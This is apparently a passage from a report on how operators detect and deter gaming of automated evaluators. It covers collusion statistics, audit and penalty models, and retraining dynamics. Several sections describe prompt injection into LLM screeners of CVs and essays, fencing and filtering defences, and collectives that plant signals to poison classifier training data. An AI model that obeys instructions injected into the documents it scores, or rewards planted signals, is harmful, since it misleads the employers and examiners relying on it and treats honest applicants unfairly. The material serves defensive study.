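*CABAL* (2026) shows the same problem in a simulation of peer review, where some reviewers collude over which papers they ask to review. One algorithm caught 16 of 18 colluders, but only by flagging 89 of the 140 reviewers. Picking 89 at random would have caught about 11. Another algorithm selected 14 of the colluders before any collusion began and 12 afterwards, because it was mostly finding reviewers with the same research interests.

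An operator should therefore run its algorithm on a period or population it believes is honest. If the algorithm finds equally dense groups there, density isn't evidence of coaching. Combining several kinds of evidence can help. In theory, combining M independent kinds with equally strong signals lowers the required signal by a factor of √M, so four kinds would halve it. The gain was smaller in the 26 campaigns because different accounts took part in different activities.

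### Shared wrong answers

Exam security specialists compare answers in a similar way on multiple-choice tests. Two good candidates will share many correct answers because both know the subject, so matching wrong answers are stronger evidence of cheating.

Suppose two candidates get the same 20 questions wrong and each question has three wrong options. If they chose independently and the options were equally tempting, they would pick the same wrong option about 7 times. The chance of 18 or more matches is about 2 in 10 million, so that many matches would be strong evidence of copying between two people who sat next to each other. But 10,000 candidates make about 50 million pairs, and if every pair had 20 shared errors like these, about 11 pairs would match this closely by chance.

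Some wrong answers are also much more popular than others. If 70% of the people who get a question wrong choose the same option, and the rest split evenly between the other two, the chance of 18 or more matches rises to about 1 in 1,700. The operator has to estimate how popular each option is, preferably among candidates of similar ability, because weak and strong candidates make different mistakes. A popular coach who teaches something incorrect can also cause matches between people who have never met.

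Essays have no fixed answer options to compare, but an operator can look for unusual errors that several essays share, such as the same invented statistic. Jason Gibson's Madagascar trap worked the same way, except that he planted the error himself.

### Scores that drift

An operator can also watch for changes in the average score, although an exploit needs many users before it shows up there. Suppose a template adds 5 points, scores have a standard deviation of 15, and 10,000 people take the test each month. If 2% of them use the template, the average rises by 0.1 points, but chance typically changes it by about 0.2 points from one month to the next. If 20% use it, the average rises by 1 point, which is easy to detect.

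A rise in scores may also mean that candidates got better, that different people are taking the test, or that the provider updated the model. To distinguish these, the operator can have people score a small random sample every month without seeing the machine's scores. If both sets of scores rise, quality has probably gone up. If only the machine's scores rise, the machine is probably rewarding something the human raters don't.

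*AI-assisted Writing* (Hao, 2026) reports such a gap at ETS, which runs the GRE graduate admissions test. When ETS compared AI-written essays with human ones, its scoring engine gave the AI-written essays higher marks than human raters did. The engine learned from human writing, in which polished language usually goes with good reasoning, but the AI-written essays were often polished without being well argued. A growing gap therefore shows that something has changed, but the cause could be AI writing, a new template or both. Human raters can also overrate essays built on a template, and then no gap appears.

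### Ranking likely gamers

When schools, firms or sellers each send in many submissions, an operator with limited time has to decide whom to check first. In *Who's Gaming the System?*, Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues (2024) explain why starting with the highest scores or the most unusual submissions can point to the wrong people. Their main example is US health insurance, where the government pays private insurers more for members with more diagnoses. Some insurers report diagnoses that their members don't have.

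In their model, an insurer whose members have a true diagnosis rate of d* reports the rate d that maximises

R(d) − λ × c(d − d*)

R is the payment, c is how hard it is to exaggerate by a given amount, and λ is the insurer's reluctance to exaggerate. Suppose the payment equals the reported rate, so R(d) = d, and c is the square of the exaggeration. Insurer A has healthy members with a true rate of 5% and a low reluctance of 10, so it reports 10%. Insurer B has sicker members with a true rate of 12% and a reluctance of 30, so it reports about 14%. An auditor who ranks them by reported rate will start with B, although A exaggerates three times as much.

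A fairer comparison uses an estimate of what A would have reported for B's members. In this example, A would have reported 17% where B reported 14%, so A comes first. Chang and colleagues estimate such figures with methods for measuring causal effects, treating each insurer like a different medical treatment given to similar patients. They then sort the insurers by comparing every pair. They prove that, if the assumptions hold, this ranks insurers correctly by their reluctance to game, even though each insurer's exact λ can't be determined from the data.

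In a simulation of 20 insurers whose members differed a lot, auditing the top seven on the method's list caught 86% of the five worst offenders on average, compared with 52% for a standard anomaly detector. When the members were alike, the best causal method tested did no better than the detector. When the members differed most, ranking insurers by reported rate did worse than choosing at random.

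The evidence from real data is much weaker. Chang and colleagues ranked US states using the records of 37,893 people in Medicare, the public insurance system for older Americans, and compared the ranking with 104 statistics about each state's healthcare. The highest positive correlation, 0.29, was with the share of outpatient therapy providers run for profit. For-profit providers have a stronger motive to exaggerate, but about five of 104 comparisons would look statistically significant by chance.

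The method's most important assumption is that gaming explains any difference that remains after accounting for background. A test company could use the method to rank language schools by how often their students write in a certain way, adjusting for age, first language and earlier scores. But a school could rank first because it teaches unusually well. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that their model ignores such differences in quality, and they recommend running a ranking alongside existing audits for a while before acting on it.

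### When AI rewrites the template

Pearson's matching tolerates small edits, but it won't catch a passage that a language model has completely reworded. A coach can have a model write a different version of a template for every client, work that used to take a tutor's time. No rare phrase then appears in six essays, so both text matching and the coincidence test fail.

Programs can compare the meaning of two texts instead of their words, but honest essays on the same question often make the same arguments. Rare details are more useful because an invented survey, a made-up relative or an unusual order of arguments may remain after people reword a template. An operator can apply the coincidence test to these details as it would to phrases, as long as it knows how often honest writers use them.

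It can also look for signs that an AI wrote the text. Hao reports that detectors can identify essays by a range of AI models with high accuracy but will need continual updates as new models appear. Even a correct result shows only that somebody used AI. In a supervised exam, a detector may give the same result for a candidate who memorised a coach's AI-written template and one who memorised a template they had generated with AI themselves.

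The operator could also compare each person's essays across retakes of a test. This could reveal a private template, which a candidate shares with nobody but may reuse on a different question. Candidates without templates repeat themselves too, so the operator would first need to know how much they do so. Samant and colleagues also plan to try techniques from forensic linguistics, which might separate the memorised and original parts of an essay by differences in style.

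When people act through accounts, rewriting a review doesn't hide which account reviewed which product, or when. Hooi and colleagues argue that links between accounts and products are harder to disguise than text, because every fake review has to create one. Groups can still vary their timing, and Zhang, Huang and colleagues report that some now review the same products at different times to avoid detection. Spreading out the reviews makes these groups less useful to customers who want results quickly. Cao and colleagues point out that buyers of fake engagement often set a deadline, which forces the accounts to act at around the same time.

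## Choosing audits, penalties and changes to the evaluator

An operator that has found an exploit can check for it more often, punish the people who use it, or change the evaluator so that the exploit stops working. Most models of strategic classification let the operator choose only the scoring rule, so the operator has to give less weight to anything people can fake. In practice, lenders also verify incomes, and admissions offices check documents. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) adds such checks and the associated penalties to the standard model.

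### When checking deters gaming

In their example, a lender scores applicants on their income, a credential and the assets they report. One applicant, who values a loan at 1, falls short. She can earn the credential, which takes effort worth 0.6, or overstate her assets, which takes 0.2. If the lender catches her overstating them, she loses the loan and suffers a penalty of 1, for a total loss of 2.

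If the lender detects 5% of false asset reports, faking costs her 0.2 + 5% × 2 = 0.3 on average. That is half of what the credential costs, so she fakes. If it detects 40%, faking costs 0.2 + 40% × 2 = 1.0, and she earns the credential. In general, checking deters her if

chance of detection × loss if caught ≥ cost of the honest route − cost of faking

The right-hand side is 0.4 here, so the break-even detection rate is 0.4 / 2 = 20%. If the honest route costs more than the loan is worth, the loan's value replaces that cost in the formula, and a deterred applicant gives up instead of improving.

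| Situation | Gain from faking | Loss if caught | Break-even detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.40 | 2 | 20% |
| Coaching cuts the cost of faking to 0.05 | 0.55 | 2 | 27.5% |
| The honest route costs 0.4 | 0.20 | 2 | 10% |
| The lender rejects fakers but adds no penalty | 0.40 | 1 | 40% |
| There is no affordable honest route | 0.80 | 2 | 40% |

In the original example, coaching can't raise the break-even above 30%, because the effort of faking can't fall below zero. Making it easier to succeed honestly, for instance with free practice material, can lower the break-even by more than coaching raises it.

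The detection rate is the share of fakes the operator catches, which may be well below the share of submissions it checks. If the lender's checks miss half the fakes, it has to check 40% of applications to catch 20% of the fakes. It also has to check for every way of faking. Overstating her income would cost the applicant 0.3, so if the lender checks only assets, she will overstate her income instead. Pearson's test takers similarly switched to templates that its detector didn't recognize.

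Ebrahimi and Franceschetti assume that people know the detection rate. If applicants believe that the lender catches 10% of fakes, they behave as though it does, even if the real figure is different. An operator therefore has good reason to publish its detection rate, even if it keeps secret what its detector looks for. Coaches have the opposite incentive, since they can charge more for a method that clients think is undetectable.

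The model treats each person separately, but coached people may be easier to catch because one copy can expose the rest. This is an inference from how shared exploits work, and nobody seems to have measured it. Suppose 200 clients use the same template and reviewers read a random 1% of all submissions. The chance that they read at least one of the 200 is 87%. If they recognise the template, the operator can search its stored submissions for the other copies, so each client's risk is far above 1%. If reviewers need to see the template twice to recognise it, the chance falls to about 60%. With only 20 clients, it is 18% even if one reading is enough, and if each client has a private template, there are no other copies to find. Niu, Shih and colleagues (2025), in *Keystroke Analysis in Digital Test Security*, look for a different kind of link between people, using keystroke and mouse data from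 the Duolingo English Test to detect copied typing and identify cheating rings.

### Why more checking can be worse

Checks also flag honest people. Suppose half of all applicants are qualified, and the unqualified half have no honest route but can fake for 0.2, so faking stops being worthwhile at a detection rate of 40%. Suppose also that a check is a tenth as likely to flag an honest applicant as to catch a faker. At a detection rate of 20%, all the unqualified applicants fake, and the lender gets 59% of its decisions right. Just below 40%, it gets about 68% right. At 40%, the faking stops and accuracy rises to 98%, with 4% of qualified applicants wrongly flagged. At 80%, the lender wrongly flags 8% of them and deters no one else, so accuracy falls to 96%. If the penalty is severe enough, some qualified people will also stop applying for fear of a false accusation.

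Accuracy wouldn't jump like this in practice, because people differ in how much effort faking takes and how much they have to lose. In a simulation of 12,000 varied applicants, the lender's results were best at a detection rate of about 80%, and public welfare was highest at about 75%. Those percentages depend on the assumed costs, but both measures peaked below full detection.

Some gaming will remain even at the best audit rate, because the same penalty hurts some people less than others. A candidate who can retake a language test next week loses less from a zero than one whose visa application is due tomorrow. In the original example, auditing 20% is enough to deter people who would lose 2, but deterring people who would lose only 1 takes 40%. Doubling the audits to deter that second group may cost more than it saves, so finding some gamers doesn't mean the audits have failed.

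### Severe penalties or frequent checks

Only the chance of detection multiplied by the loss if caught matters to a faker, so an operator can replace checks with harsher penalties. Every row below deters the applicant in the original example. The rows assume the same false flags as before, and that the harm of a false accusation grows with the square of the loss.

| Loss if caught | Detection rate | Honest people flagged, per 10,000 | Total harm to them (first row = 1) |
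|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 400 | 1 |
| 2 | 20% | 200 | 2 |
| 4 | 10% | 100 | 4 |
| 8 | 5% | 50 | 8 |

A firm that pays for the checks but not for the harm will prefer the last row, because it then runs few checks and loses few good applicants. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that the public prefers a milder penalty with more checks, because it also has to count what happens to the 50.

Their result depends on the harm rising faster than the penalty. If a penalty twice as severe did exactly twice the harm, the total harm would be the same in every row, and the public would have no reason to object to rare checks. Harm seems unlikely to stay proportional where a penalty can end a career. For a nurse, a permanent ban from the test she needs for her registration is much worse than a few rejected applications.

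The penalty that is best for the public also doesn't depend on how much people gain from faking. So when coaching makes an exploit more attractive, an operator that cares about the falsely accused should increase detection and leave the penalty unchanged.

The model assumes that people know the odds of being caught, but they may underestimate those odds when checks are rare. At a detection rate of 5%, a coach with ten clients has a 60% chance that none of them gets caught, and can then truthfully advertise a perfect record. At a detection rate of 20%, that chance falls to 11%.

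### False accusations and appeals

Even a good detector can flag many innocent people. The cheaper of Zhang and colleagues' two detectors flagged 793 CVs in their test, probably about 110 of them wrongly. An employer that automatically rejected every flagged applicant would turn those people away without cause.

A second detector can remove many of these mistakes at little expense. Running the cheap detector on every CV in the test would cost about $6, and running the page comparison on the 793 CVs it flagged would cost another $11. Running the page comparison on every CV would cost $831. The hand checks found no mistakes where the two detectors agreed, but the error rate there could still be as high as 3%, or about 15 people. A human reviewer should look at the flagged CVs on which the detectors disagree.

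Confirmed hidden text doesn't prove that the applicant meant to deceive anyone, since it may have come with a downloaded CV template. The operator can avoid judging intent by deleting the text and scoring what a reader would see. Applicants then get the score their visible CV deserves, whether or not they meant to cheat. An applicant who needed the hidden text to get the job loses that job, which is a loss of 1 in the model. At that loss, the break-even detection rate is 40%, or 55% for a coached applicant. Zhang and colleagues' cheaper detector probably catches over 90% of hidden text, so rescoring should be enough of a deterrent in most cases.

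Memorised essays are harder to deal with because the operator can't always separate the template from the candidate's own writing. Pearson first responded with an automatic zero. In 2024, as Hughes and Clesham explain, it added human raters to two speaking tasks, describing an image and retelling a lecture. The raters score the content alongside the machine and see a label summarising how much evidence of gaming the detector found. If a rater and the machine disagree about the content, a senior rater decides.

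The label helps a rater who hasn't seen a particular template before, but it may also sway one who would otherwise have passed the response. Pearson compared speaking scores with and without the human raters for 998 test takers and found a correlation of 0.95. The raters in that trial couldn't see the labels, so the result doesn't show how much labels influence raters. It would be safer for raters to mark a response before seeing the passages that matched.

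Ebrahimi and Franceschetti don't model appeals, but their formula shows roughly what an appeal process would cost in deterrence. Suppose a tenth of the fakers whom the lender catches talk their way out of it. The break-even in the original example then rises from 20% to 22%. If most of the falsely accused also win, that is a small price. A useful appeal process needs at least:

- The evidence. The person should see the hidden text or the matching passages, since nobody can answer a bare score of 0.83.
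- A reviewer who played no part in the original decision.
- A way to show real ability, such as a supervised retest or a short conversation about the work.
- A decision before the penalty takes effect, because winning an appeal after the job has gone to somebody else is worth little.

The number of successful appeals is a poor measure of how often a detector is wrong. Only two of the 32 students caught by the Madagascar trap appealed, and people with little time, money or English are probably the least likely to appeal. An operator should have people review a random sample of flags, including flags that nobody appealed.

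### Fencing off instructions and removing hidden text

A penalty is unnecessary if the exploit no longer raises the score. *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) tests two ways to do this for instructions injected into CVs. The first uses filters to remove text that a reader wouldn't see, clean up disguised characters and delete phrases that look like commands. The second, a fence, puts everything the applicant wrote between markers, and the operator tells the model in the prompt to treat the text between them as data, never as instructions.

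The benchmark has 104 synthetic CVs, 72 of them with injected instructions. An attack counts as successful only if it improves the result compared with the same CV without the injection. With no defence, every attack succeeded. Removing hidden text cut the success rate to 33.3%, all the filters together cut it to 16.7%, and the fence alone cut it to zero.

That zero is much weaker evidence than it looks, because Barach programmed the benchmark's simulated screener never to obey fenced text. Barach says that a fence will only partly stop a real model from obeying the text inside it, but argues that the fence should still rank ahead of the filters. The simulation can't establish that ranking either, because its programming guaranteed that the fence would come first.

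Tests on real models are less encouraging. *AI Security Beyond Core Domains* (Mu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that adding a line to the prompt telling the model to reject any candidate who tries to cheat reduced successful attacks by 10.1% and raised false rejections by 12.5%. Training a model to recognise foreign instructions reduced attacks by 15.4% and raised false rejections by 10.4%, and combining the two reduced attacks by 26.3%. The prompt cut attack success from about 95% to 32% for GPT-5 Mini at its lowest reasoning setting, but by only a few points for some other models. OpenAI and others have since released stronger models, so an operator needs to test the one it uses. It should also prefer a prompt that tells the model to ignore foreign instructions over one that tells it to reject the applicant, because a model told to reject will falsely accuse an applicant whenever it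 mistakes honest text for cheating.

A fence also doesn't stop hidden lists of skills from working, and these are much more common in real CVs than hidden instructions. The model will still treat a fenced list as data and give the candidate credit for it. An operator can exclude these lists by scoring only the text visible on the page. ResumeShield does this for web-style documents but doesn't yet handle PDFs, which would need character-recognition software or a similar tool.

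ResumeShield's filters take less than half a millisecond per document, and the fence adds about 55 tokens to the prompt, so an operator can apply both defences to everyone without first deciding whom to suspect. ResumeShield's detector flagged 68 of the 72 injected CVs and none of the 32 clean ones, but with so few clean CVs, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 9%. The four CVs it missed all contained reworded instructions in visible text, which a human reader would probably notice. Barach recommends sending flagged CVs to a person instead of rejecting them, partly because unusual formatting can result from the tools and templates available to an applicant.

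### Training a grader on known exploits

Some exploits work because the grader makes a mistake that the operator can train it to avoid. Yarmohammadtoosky, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security and Strengthening Defenses in Automated Short-Answer Grading Systems*, did this with a system for medical exams. The system gives each new answer the same mark as the most similar answer that people have already marked. The researchers had 36,735 real answers to 71 questions, and generated thousands of fake ones using three strategies that a student who didn't know the answer might try.

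The table shows how many of the fake answers the grader accepted. In the third column, the grader's training included examples of all three strategies. In the last column, it included examples of only the two strategies not being tested.

| Strategy | Before | Trained on all three | Trained on the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words copied from the question | 6.1% | 1.7% | 6.7% |
| A summary of the case | 18.9% | 3.6% | 4.0% |
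| Several possible answers at once | 43.5% | 4.1% | 6.7% |

The grader stayed about as accurate on real answers, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of about 0.98 before and after. Training on known strategies also protected it quite well against unfamiliar ones in two of the three cases, but gave no protection against copied words. An operator therefore can't assume that a grader trained this way will resist new strategies from coaches.

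Replacing a grader can fix one weakness but introduce another. The researchers also asked GPT-4, with no special training, to mark 100 fake answers of each kind. It wrongly accepted only 1% of those that listed several answers, but 11% of those made of copied words. It was also less accurate on real answers, marking 93% of them correctly.

Simple checks are sometimes enough. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness in LLM based Automated Essay Scoring*, Ravindran and Choi (2025) fooled the scorer by repeating an essay, but they note that a program can easily detect duplicated text before scoring starts.

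### Larger question pools and random criteria

If a test draws one essay question from a pool of 20, a student who has memorised ten essays has a 50% chance of getting one she knows. With a pool of 1,000, the chance is 1%. Samant and colleagues explain that large pools made memorising whole essays impractical, but that test takers then turned to templates, which fit almost any question. A larger pool still stops leaked answers, but it gives little protection against templates, and the operator has to write and test every new question.

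New tasks can stop existing templates from working. In August 2025, Pearson added a task that asks test takers to respond to a situation and another that asks them to summarise a group discussion. Hughes and Clesham want more tasks that are hard to answer with memorised responses, but they expect people to learn to game those too as long as the stakes are high.

Randomly rejecting some applicants can deter faking, but it can also turn away most of the qualified ones. Suppose a lender can't check asset reports, so it accepts only a random share of the people who report enough assets. A loan is worth 1 to an unqualified applicant, and faking a good report costs him 0.2. Random acceptance deters him only if his chance of getting the loan is 20% or less. Qualified applicants submit the same report and have the same chance, so at least 80% of them are rejected. If coaching cuts the cost of faking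 to 0.05, at least 95% are rejected. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that no random acceptance rule can do better in this setting.

An operator could instead randomise the criteria, for example by scoring each applicant on three out of ten. An applicant who has gamed three of the ten would then be scored on an average of only 0.9 of those three. But a coach can sell a package that covers all ten, and a language model can rewrite an application to fit ten criteria almost as easily as three. Equally good applicants would also get different scores depending on which criteria were drawn. It is usually fairer to score everyone on the same criteria and choose at random whose claims to verify.

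### Human review and evidence that is hard to fake

Human review is most useful where an exploit can change a decision. In Ravindran and Choi's experiment, repeating the essay raised scores by about one point for essays that human raters gave 3 or 4 out of 6, but by only 0.27 for those rated 6. Pass marks often fall around 3 or 4 on such a scale.

If an exploit adds at most 5 points and the pass mark is 65, everyone who passed because of it has a score from 65 to just under 70. Reviewers should concentrate on that band and mark the work without seeing the machine's score. If scores follow a bell curve with an average of 65 and a standard deviation of 15, the band contains about 13% of candidates. Also reading essays just below the pass mark would help honest people whose scores are too low, but it won't find anyone who passed by using the exploit.

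This works only for exploits with small effects. The instruction that Karjus and colleagues added to Estonian essays raised some scores by 16 points out of 27, so the band would cover most of the scale. The approach is also harder to use for a language test whose scores go to hundreds of universities with different requirements.

The most durable change is to ask for evidence that is hard to fake, such as a supervised work sample or a record that a former employer confirms. In the original example, raising the cost of faking from 0.2 to 0.5 lowers the break-even check rate from 20% to 5%. At 0.6 or more, the lender wouldn't need any checks to deter this applicant. But such evidence takes everyone's time, including honest applicants', and a former employer may not reply. An operator can limit the burden by asking only shortlisted applicants for it.

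### How often to update a detector

A detector's hit rate falls as coaches change their templates. Suppose a detector catches 60% of templated essays just after an update and loses 5 percentage points a month. The test receives 1,000 templated essays a month, each one the detector misses does $10 worth of harm, and an update costs $4,000. The table compares update schedules by their average monthly costs. "Extra misses" are essays that a freshly updated detector would have caught.

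| Months between updates | Hit rate just before the next update | Cost of updates | Harm from extra misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | $4,000 | $250 | $4,250 |
| 2 | 50% | $2,000 | $500 | $2,500 |
| 4 | 40% | $1,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| 6 | 30% | $667 | $1,500 | $2,167 |
| 8 | 20% | $500 | $2,000 | $2,500 |

The best interval is

T = √(2K / (N × h × d))

where K is the cost of an update, N the number of templated essays a month, h the harm from each miss and d the share of detection lost each month. Here T is √(8,000 / 500) = 4 months. Any interval from three to six months costs within about 8% of the minimum, so rough estimates will do.

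The formula assumes that the number of templated essays stays constant, but more people will start using templates if the hit rate falls below the break-even. The hit rate falls below a break-even of 27.5% after six and a half months, so the four-month schedule is safe. It falls below a break-even of 45% after three months, so in that case the operator should update every three months, even though this costs slightly more according to the formula.

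The operator can save money by separating small updates from large ones. Pearson, for example, adds new templates to its list in minor updates and changes the underlying algorithm in major ones. Samant and colleagues also check a sample of flagged essays by hand when setting the cut-off for a flag, and an operator should include that work in K.

More frequent updates could also make the hit rate fall faster, if each release prompts coaches to write new templates. The operator can test this by comparing the monthly decline when releases were close together with the decline when they were far apart. It might also vary the release dates, so that coaches can't plan around them, and run each new version on stored essays, so that people who used a template just before an update still face some risk. The operator would then have to say in advance how long a score remains provisional, because universities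 may already have acted on it.

### Matching the response to the problem

The table assumes that the operator has already confirmed that the behaviour raises scores without improving the work.

| What the operator finds | What to change | What to do about the people involved |
|---|---|---|
| Text that software reads but people can't see | Score only the visible page | Rescore without the text; no need to judge intent |
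| Instructions aimed at a language-model judge | Fence off the submission, filter it, and test the model actually in use | Send to a reviewer; penalise only with evidence of intent |
| A template shared by many people | Add it to the detector's list and search stored submissions | Lower the mark after human review, with a right of appeal |
| A trick that the grader wrongly accepts | Train the grader on examples, then test it on strategies it hasn't seen | Correct the marks; the grader made the mistake |
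| An exploit that adds a few points | Have people mark the scores just above the cut-off | Use the human mark |
| Claims that are easy to fake | Ask for evidence that is hard to fake, or verify a random share of claims | Announce a moderate penalty and keep detection above the break-even |
| Many flags that turn out to be wrong | Add a second detector or raise the cut-off for a flag | Suspend automatic penalties and review past cases |
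| A falling hit rate | Run the next version on old and new submissions, then update | Keep the penalty the same and restore detection |

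## Retraining an evaluator on data from coordinated users

In the models so far, an operator sets a rule and people respond to it. If the operator retrains its evaluator on what people submit, their submissions can also change the rule. The pupils in the imagined school district all end good history answers with the same irrelevant word, which trains the grader to reward that word, so they don't need to find out what it already rewards. Retraining can cause problems even when nobody coordinates.

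### When an evaluator changes the data it learns from

Performative prediction is the study of models that change the data they later learn from. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an influential forecast would change the economic activity it described. Similarly, if a popular traffic service predicts that a road will be quiet, drivers can switch to it and fill it up.

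The usual response to changing data is to retrain, but whether that works depends on how strongly people react. In the earlier example based on Frankel and Kartik's model, people gamed a score more when it counted for more, and an operator that kept refitting its rule ended up giving the score a weight of 0.68. Suppose a coach now triples the effect of everybody's gaming. Each refit gives

new weight = 1 / (1 + k × old weight²)

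where k is the variance that gaming adds to scores at a weight of 1, divided by the variance in quality. It was 1 in the original example and is 9 after the coaching.

| Refit | Weight in the original example | Weight after the coaching |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Eventually | Settles at 0.68 | Alternates between 0.87 and 0.13 |

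After the coaching, a high weight makes people game so much that the scores contain little information about quality, so the next refit gives them almost no weight. People then have little reason to game, so the new data contain little gaming and the following refit raises the weight again. In the rounds with a weight of 0.87, the operator's squared error is about five times what it would be if the operator ignored the scores. There is a stable weight at about 0.40, but each refit overshoots it. If the operator moved only halfway towards each new fit, the weight would go from 1 to 0.55 to 0.41 and then settle at 0.40.

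Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a general condition, proved by Perdomo and colleagues, under which retraining converges to a single stable model. The condition is that s × b / c is below 1, where s is how far the data shift when the model changes by one unit, b is how strongly such a shift changes the slope of the model's loss (its measure of error), and c is how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. Each round then multiplies the remaining distance to that model by at most s × b / c. At a factor of 0.5, four rounds remove about 94% of the distance. At 1 or more, the operator has no such guarantee.

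A stable model looks optimal on the data its own use produces, but it may not be the best model available. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data an operator collects while using such a model never contradict it. In the original example, the stable weight of 0.68 produced a higher error than a weight of 0.59, but an operator who only refits the model would never discover this.

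### How a small group can teach a classifier

People can also steer retraining on purpose. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) model a collective whose members all add the same signal to their data and pair it with a label they choose. For example, members might put an unusual symbol in their CVs and label those CVs "web developer". The collective succeeds if the trained classifier then gives that label to CVs that contain the symbol.

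For a classifier that fits its training data optimally, they prove that

S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − α) / α) × ξ × Δ

- S(α) is the share of people who would get the chosen label if they added the signal.
- α is the collective's share of the training data.
- ξ is the share of ordinary submissions that already contain the signal.
- Δ is the largest lead that another label has over the chosen one in ordinary data, for any submission with the signal. It can't be more than 1.

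The bound comes from counting labels. For each possible submission with the signal, the classifier picks the label it most often has in the training data. All of the collective's data carry the chosen label. Ordinary submissions with the signal make up a share (1 − α) × ξ of the training data, and among them another label leads the chosen one by at most Δ. They can therefore outnumber collective data that make up at most (1 − α) × ξ × Δ of the training data. Dividing by α, the collective's share of the training data, gives the largest possible failure rate.

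Suppose a platform trains on 100,000 CVs. The table compares the success guaranteed to collectives of 200 and 2,000 people in the worst case where Δ is 1.

| Ordinary CVs that contain the signal | 200 members (α = 0.2%) | 2,000 members (α = 2%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 99.95% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50.1% | 95.1% |
| 1 in 100 | No guarantee | 51% |

A small group with a very rare signal can do better than a group ten times its size with a more common one. The bound is only a minimum, so a collective without a guarantee may still succeed. The guarantee is weaker when the classifier fits its training data less well. Hardt and colleagues corrected that part of their analysis in August 2024, so the revised version is the one to use for the full formula.

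Many people can't choose their own labels, but the pupils' plan can still work because their teachers supply the high marks. Hardt and colleagues prove a similar bound for this case, but it is weaker, especially if the chosen label is unlikely for some ordinary submissions.

A coach's clients could even skew the next grader by accident. If human raters mark answers that follow the coach's template generously when they are unsure, and the operator trains its next grader on those marks, the grader may learn to reward the template's phrases.

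### Experiments on freelancers' CVs

Hardt and colleagues tested the theory on 29,783 CVs from a freelancing platform. They trained DistilBERT, a small language model from 2019, on 25,000 of them to predict which of ten IT skills each freelancer had. Across more than 2,000 training runs, they varied how many CVs contained an unusual symbol.

When members could change both their text and their label, the collective consistently controlled the predictions with well under 0.5% of the training data, or fewer than 125 CVs. When they could change only the text, they needed about 10% of the CVs that already had the target label, which was 1% to 5% of all the CVs, depending on how common the label was. Even then, the model usually included the chosen skill among its predictions but didn't reliably rank it first.

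Training the model for longer made the collective more successful, as the theory predicts for a classifier that fits its data more closely. How often the symbol appeared within a CV made little difference.

These experiments are more than three years old, and DistilBERT is tiny by current standards. Many evaluators are now large language models that follow a written rubric. Users' submissions can't change how such an evaluator scores later ones unless the operator trains it on them or includes them in its prompt as examples. The percentages are most relevant to operators that train their own classifiers.

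### Predicting success, making mistakes and meeting rivals

A collective would like to know whether its plan will work before its members take any risk. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2025), in *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms*, show how members can estimate this by pooling their unaltered data. They count how often the signal already occurs and with which labels, then subtract a margin for sampling error. For a single estimated share, the margin is

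√(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

where n is the number of members and δ is the accepted chance of being wrong. At δ = 5%, the margin is 3.9 percentage points with 1,000 members and 0.39 points with 100,000.

A collective with 1% of the users can predict its success much better on a platform of ten million people than on one of 100,000, because it can pool data from 100,000 members rather than 1,000. Gauthier and colleagues conclude that large platforms may be more exposed. When members are planting a signal, however, the larger sample improves only their forecast, because they do the same thing whatever they estimate. When they have to work out which label to use, for instance to stop a model from giving a particular rating, the larger sample also improves their plan.

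In a simulation of a car-rating platform with a million records, a collective tried to get certain SUVs rated "Poor". The bound implied that it needed about 10% of the records, but just under 5% was enough. That is far more than in the CV experiments, probably because the signal was a combination of ordinary car features instead of a symbol that hardly anybody uses. The calculation assumes that members are typical users, but people who campaign against SUVs probably own fewer of them.

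Members also make mistakes. In *Sync or Sink*, Karan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) repeated the CV experiment with some members using the wrong symbol, putting it in the wrong place or choosing the wrong label. When the collective supplied 0.5% of the data, errors in both the symbol and the label cut the success rate from nearly 100% to below 60%, while errors in the symbol alone lowered it much less.

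A collective with 0.25% of the data and a 10% error rate did better than one with 0.5% and a 40% error rate. The larger collective had more members who followed the instructions correctly (0.3% of the data, compared with 0.225%), so the mistakes themselves apparently did harm. This suggests that a coach who hands out finished text could teach a model more effectively than a forum where people pass on a tip in their own words.

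Recruiting members is another difficulty. Suppose the chosen label is worth 1 to each person, joining costs c, and non-members get a share r of the benefit. Hardt and colleagues show that joining is worthwhile only if

S(α) > c / (1 − r)

Suppose success is worth 1, joining costs 0.2, and non-members get a share r of the benefit. If r is 0.5, people will join once the success rate exceeds 40%. If r is 0.9, joining is never worthwhile. A signal that anyone can copy makes r close to 1. A coach can avoid this problem by putting the signal in a template that clients buy for other reasons.

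Separate groups can interfere with each other without knowing it. Karan, Karahalios and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives*, gave two groups different symbols and different target occupations. Each group succeeded almost every time when it acted alone, but success rates fell as low as 25% when both acted. The likely cause was the tokenizer, which splits text into units for the model and treated the two symbols as identical. With another pair of symbols, groups with different target occupations helped each other when few people took part. Groups that used different symbols for the same occupation did not noticeably harm each other.

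*Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) adds a penalty for competition to the bound. With an optimal classifier, a group's penalty is the share of other groups' data that contains its signal, multiplied by the combined size of the groups that want a different label and divided by the group's own size. Suppose two groups each control 1% of the data and want different labels. If a tenth of each group's data contains the other's signal, each loses 10 percentage points from its guarantee. If they use the same signal, each loses 100 points, so neither has any guarantee left.

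*A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) extends this to limited samples and distinguishes between allied, neutral and adversarial groups. If four groups each control 0.5% of the data and use the same signal for the same label, they act like one group with 2%. If their signals are unrelated, each acts with only its own 0.5%. If they use the same signal for different labels, they void each other's guarantees.

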